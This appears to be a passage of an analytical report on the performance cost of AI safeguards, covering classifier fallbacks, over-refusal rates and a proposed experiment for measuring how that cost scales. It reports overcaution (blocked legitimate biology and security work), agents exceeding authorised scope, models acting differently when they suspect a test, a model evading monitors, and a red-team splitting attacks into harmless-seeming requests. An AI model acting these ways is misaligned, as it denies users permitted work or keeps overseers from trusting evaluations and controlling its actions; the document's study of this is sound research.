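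Even without a Mythos score, the number of interventions limits how much the safeguards could have lowered Fable 5.1's score. Anthropic ran the model for 324 trials on Toolathlon, a test of office and data work with many software tools. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, took over part or all of 11 trials, and the classifiers ended another four, which counted as failures. If all 15 failed and would otherwise have succeeded, the safeguards lowered the score by 4.6 points. The loss was probably nearer 1 point, because Opus 4.8 completes 79.9% of these tasks by itself.

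### How often the classifiers intervene

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and that Fable performed "effectively the same" as Mythos in the rest. If so, the safeguards would cause failures in fewer than 5% of sessions even if every session that triggered them failed.

The share of sessions with a fallback can be much higher for agents that work for a long time. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. When Anthropic ran this test with both single Fable 5.1 agents and teams of them, the fallback model answered at least one turn in 72% of runs, but under 1% of all turns. If each turn had an independent 0.5% chance of a fallback, a run of 250 turns would have a 71% chance of at least one. The task may also trigger the classifiers unusually often, since they block searches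 for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

The share of sessions can also understate the problem. A biologist who finds that Fable 5 won't answer most biology questions will probably stop asking, and the statistics don't include the sessions that would have followed.

### What a blocked request loses

In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks when the classifiers blocked requests outright. With the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, users get roughly that model's performance. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly independently confirmed part of this, reporting in Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on every turn of authorised exploitation work.

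The loss can be large for a professional who has permission to attack a system. In a test of writing working exploits against an old version of the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Fable falls back to the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, so the loss on this test is probably more than 45 percentage points.

Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The table uses Anthropic's scores to estimate how much performance would be lost if Opus 5 did all the work in each test. This assumes that Opus 5's own safeguards wouldn't block any of it.

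| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% | 9.1 points |
| Analysing gene activity in tissue | 77.6% | 72.5% | 5.1 points |
| Designing protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% | 3.6 points |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 77.2% | 80.0% | −2.8 points |
| Biology data problems that experts couldn't solve | 44.1% | 51.8% | −7.7 points |

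On the last two tests, a user whose request was blocked would get a better answer. The negative prices don't contradict the theory, because a developer with no safety requirement could also send those requests to Opus 5.

With this kind of safeguard, the loss to legitimate users and the protection against attackers both depend on how much less capable the older model is. If it is nearly as good at a task, neither a legitimate researcher nor an attacker loses much. Safety therefore depends on the size of the gap on the most dangerous tasks, which these tests may not represent.

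A fallback can also reduce safety in other ways. Anthropic found that the complete Fable 5.1 system did slightly worse on several measures of alignment, because the older models that take over are less well aligned.

### Over-refusal by the model itself

Anthropic also tests how often its models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects (over-refusal), with and without the instructions that its consumer app, claude.ai, gives them. Some of these instructions concern safety, so this is another comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard. The table shows the results across seven languages, without and then with the instructions. The last column is the rise in over-refusal divided by the rise in safe responses.

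| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Over-refusal | Extra refusals per point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 0.38 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 0.22 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% | 0.07 |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest price in the table, and Sonnet 5, which scores lower on most capability tests, has the highest. But Fable 5.1 gave the largest number of harmful answers before the instructions were added, so the instructions may have prevented many easy cases. The instructions may also differ between models.

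All these tests ran without the production classifiers. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0.34% therefore includes only the model's own refusals, not harmless requests that a classifier sends to an older model.

### The cost of running classifiers

In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, adding this kind of safeguard to an existing model raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power required by 23.7%. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and a 40-fold reduction in computing power. That reduction is relative to a newer baseline classifier, so it can't be applied to the 23.7%.

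Most of the saving in computing power comes from checking in two stages, as Anthropic also does for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1. A small probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. For example, the probe might add 0.1% to the computing power needed, and the classifier, which would add 20% if it checked all traffic, might check only 5% of it. Together they would add 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.1%.

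The two papers report far fewer refusals than Fable 5's rate of nearly 5% of sessions, partly because their classifiers cover a much narrower range of requests. How much a developer chooses to block can therefore affect the price of safety more than the classifier's efficiency does.

### Withheld abilities and delayed releases

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic accepted more over-refusal to avoid holding back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but work on viruses, toxins and molecular design still triggered them. Anthropic says this left the model unusable for professional biology research.

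Safety measures also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention from business customers who use Fable or Mythos, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Comparing the two versions' scores on the same authorised security work would show how much the restrictions lower performance, as the comparison of Fable and Mythos does.

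OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike the training pauses, this decision withheld a model whose release was already planned. For as long as the delay lasts, customers lose the extra work they could have done with GPT-6.1 instead of GPT-6. The net loss may be smaller, because they would also have had to check for and undo whatever the agent did without permission.

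### Confining a high price to a few tasks

A developer that makes all its agents much slower or more expensive for safety's sake will probably lose customers to one that doesn't. But if catastrophic harm is possible in only a small share of tasks, a developer could use very slow or expensive safeguards only for those tasks and lighter ones elsewhere.

Suppose 0.2% of tasks are dangerous and treating them safely takes 50 times the usual computing power, for example because several other models check every step. The average increase is

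$$0.002\times(50-1)=9.8\%$$

The peak price is 4,900%, but most customers never pay it. Most also never experience the largest losses in performance, as in the earlier example of the rule about customer records. A small average keeps the product competitive but can hide a large loss for the few users affected.

This only works if the developer can tell which tasks are dangerous. If the share of dangerous tasks is $q$, and a classifier catches a share $r$ of them but also flags a share $f$ of harmless tasks, the share that gets the expensive treatment is

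$$qr+(1-q)f$$

With $q=0.2\%$, $r=90\%$ and $f=1\%$, this is about 1.2% of all tasks. The average increase in computing power rises from 9.8% to 58%, and about 85% of the tasks that get extra protection are harmless. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the increase would be only about 11%. At either rate, a tenth of the dangerous tasks still get no extra protection.

A task can also be dangerous even when each step looks harmless, as in the earlier example of the leaked customer list. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic, split attacks into requests that seemed defensive or educational. It got useful material in ten sessions, and four ended in a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own, so Fable may have added little.

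A company can partly avoid this problem by restricting what an agent can do. If only one agent can release payments, the company can put its most resource-intensive checks there without classifying the work of every other agent. This is harder when the danger comes from information, because an agent can give dangerous advice without any special permission.

### Changing safeguards

Fable's safeguards have changed often since June. At first, Anthropic hid a restriction on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models. It then told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible, but warned of more false alarms. A hidden restriction makes outside measurements hard to interpret because a tester may mistake a blocked ability for a weakness in the model. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after launch because the description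 of this safeguard was out of date.

Anthropic later suspended Fable 5, then redeployed it with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Other changes reduced blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions with Fable 5.1. That may be the same reduction Anthropic announced in August, so the two shouldn't be added together. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives the company's figure of about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1.

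These reductions don't show that more capable models have a lower price of safety. Anthropic rewrote its rules, retrained its classifiers and decided to allow some work it had previously blocked. It could have made many of these changes for an older model. Greater capability can also lead to stricter safeguards. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger cyber capabilities, and expected that model's classifiers to trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

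The loss per blocked request can also rise while the number of blocks falls. On the Firefox test, Anthropic reports that the success rate without safeguards rose from 88.4% with Mythos 5 to 98.0% with Mythos 5.1. Because cybersecurity requests to Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 in both cases, the loss per blocked request on this test rose by 9.6 points. The average loss may have risen or fallen, depending on how many legitimate requests of this kind the classifiers blocked, which a percentage change in all blocks doesn't show.

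Nearly all these figures come from the company that sells the models, which also chooses the tests. In the published results for version 5.2, only one test has scores for both Fable and Mythos, and the cybersecurity and protein-design scores are for Mythos alone. The results therefore don't show how much the safeguards reduce performance on the tests where they should reduce it most. Outsiders can run Fable on their own tests, but only vetted organisations can run Mythos for comparison.

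## What measurement would show the direction of the price

The evidence so far doesn't show whether frontier agents lose more or less performance to safety as they become more capable, because none of it compares matched agents of different sizes at the same level of safety. An experiment could measure this by training a pair of agents at each of several capability levels, one with the safety requirement and one without.

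### The quantity to estimate

At each level of capability $N$, the experimenter trains two agents from the same pretrained model. One only learns to do its jobs. The other also gets safety training until it breaks a rule in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its runs and refuses at most a share $\omega$ of legitimate requests. If they complete shares $P_0$ and $P_{\varepsilon,\omega}$ of their jobs, the price of safety is

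$$p(N)=P_0(N)-P_{\varepsilon,\omega}(N)$$

The first agent gets credit for jobs it completes by breaking rules, since giving up those jobs is part of the price. The direction of the price is whether $p$ rises or falls as $N$ increases while both limits stay the same.

The experiment needs both limits because an agent that refuses everything breaks no rules, and the scored jobs may include too few borderline requests to reveal this. Canale also limits lost capability, which suits a study of training effort. Here, that limit would remove the highest prices from the data, because a model that lost more capability than allowed would count as never having reached the target.

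A trained model's violation rate will rarely match a limit exactly, so experimenters can train each model with several amounts of safety data and interpolate. If one version completes 72% of jobs with violations in 3% of runs, and another completes 66% with violations in 1%, the estimated completion rate at a 2% limit is 69%. Measuring a violation rate near 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 runs.

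### Matching the two agents

Canale's protocol calls for at least five sizes from one model family, all trained on the same data with the same recipe, with the largest at least 100 times the size of the smallest. This is hard to arrange for agents because the smallest models may be unable to finish any job, in which case safety measures cannot lower their completion rate. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability, since many recent open models use only some of their parameters for each token. Canale therefore recommends also plotting results against training compute and a capability score.

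The safety method has to be the same at every model size. Xie and colleagues removed most of one model's performance loss just by rephrasing its training examples, and a change that large between sizes would hide most trends. A result from one method applies only to that method, so the experimenter should repeat the series with an unrelated one.

Both agents also need equal tuning, meaning the same number of trial runs to find good training settings. Suppose the true price is 10 points at every size. At the smallest size, both agents score one point below their best. At the largest, the experimenter can do only two trial runs for the safe agent, which scores six points below its best, while the other agent is still only one point below. The measured price rises from 10 to 15, although the true price has not changed.

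The agent without the safety requirement should get a placebo, such as extra training on the same number of harmless examples. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) shows why. An agent broke rules in 21.4% of cases after another agent sent it a recommendation, in 5.0% after a neutral message in the same format, and in 1.0% when the recommendation was hidden. About a fifth of the recommendation's apparent effect therefore came from receiving any message at all.

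### Rules in words, checked by code

An experimenter can write each rule twice, as a sentence for the agent and as a program for scoring. The agent reads "do not pay an invoice without approval", and the program checks whether an approval existed when the payment went out. The program provides an exact cost function for scoring, as in the robot experiments, while the agent still has to interpret language. Unfinished-Bench also checks its rules in code.

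Zhu's agents choose between checking a requirement before acting, acting immediately, and doing nothing. The program runs each choice in two simulated workplaces that differ in one fact, such as whether an approval exists. Acting immediately completes the job in one workplace but breaks the rule in the other. Doing nothing is safe in both but completes no work. A second program produced the intended result in all 1,200 reference cases, but it worked from the same written specifications. No person checked that the code matched what the sentences mean, and an experimenter should add that check.

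A third agent could get the same safety training, plus a tool that runs the scoring program on any action it is considering. This agent, like the robots trained with the true cost, would help separate the loss caused by the rule from the loss caused by misreading the rule. As agents improve, one loss could grow while the other shrinks.

### How precise the measurement has to be

Canale's protocol fits a straight line to the logarithm of the safety burden against the logarithm of model size. The slope is the exponent in the power law. If the burden is the price, an exponent of 0 means that the price stays the same, and an exponent of 0.3 means that it doubles with each tenfold increase in size. For evenly spaced sizes on the logarithmic scale, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

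$$\frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt S},\qquad S=(R\ln 10)^2\,\frac{m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of sizes and $R$ is the number of tenfold steps they span. The residual spread, $\sigma$, is the typical distance of the measurements from the line, and $t_{m-2}$ is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer sizes. Five sizes spanning two tenfold steps give $3.18\,\sigma/3.64$, or $0.87\,\sigma$.

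To know the exponent to within 0.1, the experimenter therefore needs a spread of no more than about 0.11, so that the price at each size typically lies within about 11% of the fitted trend. The spread in Canale's study of Pythia was 0.59. In a five-size experiment, that would give an interval of ±0.51, too wide to distinguish a price that doubles with each tenfold increase in model size from one that falls. A narrower range of sizes also widens the interval. If only the four Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters can do the jobs, the half-width is about $2.5\,\sigma$.

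Small prices are harder to measure. If two agents complete 80% and 70% of their jobs, measuring the 10-point price with a standard error of 11% of its value takes about 3,000 independent runs per agent. If they complete 80% and 78%, the same relative precision takes nearly 70,000. Giving both agents the same jobs reduces the number of runs needed, but differences between repeated training runs add noise.

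A logarithmic scale also fails when safety training improves performance, because the measured price is then negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Dropping those results would bias the estimate upward. If the true price were zero and each measurement had a standard error of 2 points, about half the results would be negative, and the rest would average 1.6 points.

Canale therefore recommends treating lost capability as a signed quantity. The experimenter can fit the price in percentage points against the logarithm of size, and the formula still applies. With five sizes spanning a hundredfold range, the interval for the change in price per tenfold increase in size is about $\pm 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now in percentage points.

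Canale also requires a decision rule before the experiment starts. For example, the rule could be that the price grows if the whole interval lies above 1 point per tenfold increase, shrinks if it lies below −1, and is roughly constant if it lies between −1 and 1. Any other result would leave the direction undetermined. Showing that the price is roughly constant would then require a spread below half a point.

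### When the price grows and shrinks at once

The invented data below show five pairs of agents that meet the same safety limits. The last column gives an interpolated estimate of the size at which an unconstrained agent would match the safe agent's score.

| Parameters | Jobs completed without limits | Jobs completed with limits | Price in points | Price as a percentage | Equivalent unconstrained size |
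|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 6% | 4 | 40% | below the range |
| 3.2 billion | 20% | 14% | 6 | 30% | 1.6 billion |
| 10 billion | 35% | 26% | 9 | 26% | 5 billion |
| 32 billion | 55% | 43% | 12 | 22% | 16 billion |
| 100 billion | 80% | 65% | 15 | 19% | 50 billion |

The price can correctly be described as rising, falling, or constant, depending on the unit. It rises from 4 to 15 in points, falls from 40% to 19% as a percentage, and stays constant at half the model's size when expressed in terms of model size.

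For a customer, the price in points is the number of extra jobs per hundred that an agent would finish without the limits. It is the figure to weigh against the harm that the limits prevent, and it also measures how tempting it is to remove them. The percentage is the share of the agent's usefulness lost to the limits, so it shows whether that share is shrinking. The equivalent size shows how far safety sets a developer back. Canale suggests a similar conversion into training compute. If a developer's models double in size every year, the setback in this table is always one year.

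### Agents that recognise tests

An agent may behave better when it suspects a test. *SayDo (2026)*, a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. If the largest agent in an experiment breaks rules in 2% of test runs but 4% of real ones, it has not met a 2% limit, and its measured price is probably too low. If smaller agents behave the same way in both settings, this error also makes the price appear to grow more slowly than it does.

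The error can also go the other way, making models look worse in a test than they are in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models did in a test of respecting warnings and in roughly comparable real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was testing whether they resist malicious instructions.

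Those errors are large compared with the progress developers report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a test with the same name, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the warning in 64% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 19%.

Agents can also become suddenly more or less likely to suspect a test from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one line to a task to say that the task measured behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative and tested only this change because such measurements are expensive. An experimenter who could afford it would repeat the test for every agent in a series. A small difference would not prove that an agent was unaware of the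 test, because the agent may have recognised it without the extra line.

Awareness of being tested also does not clearly grow with size in open models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models (2026)* trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether a prompt was a test. The best score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.756 for the smallest Gemma 2 model to 0.586 for the largest, and went up and down with size across Qwen 2.5 models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models (2025)* argues for a regular trend but excluded Qwen models because their results were anomalous. The experimenter therefore has to check awareness at each size.

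Replaying real work makes tests more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, and a judge model mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are minimums, because awareness of being tested doesn't always appear in a model's written reasoning, as Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.

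### Evaluators weaker than the agent

If an evaluator catches 90% of the smallest agent's violations but only 50% of the largest agent's, and measures a 2% violation rate for both, the true rates are about 2.2% and 4%. The largest agent then looks as safe as the smallest despite giving up less performance.

This is a realistic concern for evaluators that read an agent's reasoning. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, and Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to. Code that inspects payments and permissions doesn't depend on the agent's account of its actions, though it can miss violations outside the systems it inspects.

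Canale recommends planting known violations at each size and counting how many the evaluator finds. If it finds half, the experimenter can lower the measured limit from 2% to 1%. Planted violations may be easier to find than natural ones, so this correction could be too small. The protocol also calls for two kinds of attacker, one that stays the same and one that grows with the agent. The difference between the two trends shows how much of the result comes from the attacker's strength.

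### Ceilings and longer jobs

Measuring the price of safety on a fixed set of jobs can produce a false trend. Suppose that an agent's chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is its ability relative to the difficulty of the job, and that safety limits always lower $a$ by 0.5. The price, measured as the drop in success rate, is 1.8 percentage points at $a=-3$, 12.2 at $a=0$ and 2.8 at $a=3$. It rises and then falls as agents improve, even though the loss of ability is constant, because weak agents usually fail and strong agents usually succeed with or without the limits.

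OpenAI has already dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. To avoid this problem, an experimenter needs jobs of several difficulties, so that every agent has some it completes about half the time. Converting the price into equivalent model size or training compute also helps, as long as scores aren't close to the maximum.

People also give more capable agents longer jobs. If following a rule adds a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, an agent's success rate falls by about 10% over 100 steps. A better agent might halve that chance but work for 1,000 steps, and its success rate would then fall by 39%. The price per job would roughly quadruple even though the price per step halved.

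Zhu's jobs consist of a single choice, so they cannot show this effect. The experimenter would have to give every agent jobs of several lengths, then report the price at a fixed length and at the length each agent usually handles. The fixed-length price would show whether agents are getting better at working within rules, and the price at the usual length would show how much customers lose.

### Predictions that could fail

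The next table sets out what different views of the price predict.

| View | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agents find more safe plans | The price in points falls, including between the two largest sizes | It rises, or levels off well above zero, on jobs below the ceiling |
| Stronger agents find better forbidden plans | The price rises, mainly where a rule blocks the best plan | It falls on those jobs while unconstrained agents still break the rule often |
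| Stronger agents understand rules better | The gap between safe agents with and without the checking tool narrows | The gap stays the same or widens |
| The price comes mostly from weak training | Safety methods differ more than sizes, and further tuning lowers the price | Unrelated methods agree on the price at each size |

More than one of these views can be right. Stronger agents may misread fewer rules but have more to gain from breaking them. Young's theory predicts that some losses shrink with model width while others remain, which suggests that trends will differ between jobs. Researchers should therefore report each type of job separately and state before the experiment whether their prediction concerns points, percentages or equivalent size.

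Researchers can also test how far the trend extends by fitting it without the largest model and predicting that model's price. A failed prediction would be a strong reason not to extrapolate to frontier agents, while a successful one would support extrapolating slightly beyond the tested sizes.

### What only developers can run

Outside researchers can run the whole design on open models. Canale's main study of Qwen2.5 needed 67 training runs and 68 hours of processor time, but agents that act through tools would need far more. With five model sizes and 3,000 jobs for each agent, the final measurement alone takes 30,000 job runs.

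Only developers can extend the series to closed frontier models, because they have the smaller models trained with the same recipe, the versions from before safety training, and the records of real work to replay. They would have to keep the unconstrained agents in sealed environments with simulated tools. Comparing Fable with Mythos would not be a substitute because both have had the same safety training.

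Developers can also look inside a closed model for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic noted that the model might also use these representations to recognise misuse in real conversations, so the increase may not show how it behaves outside tests.

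Outsiders may find it harder to get access to the right versions of a model than to do enough runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days and reported 10,000 runs of one scenario, but it did not have a matching copy without safety training. A developer could solve this without releasing that copy. The developer would run both agents on its own computers, and an outside group would write the jobs, register the analysis in advance and check the logs.
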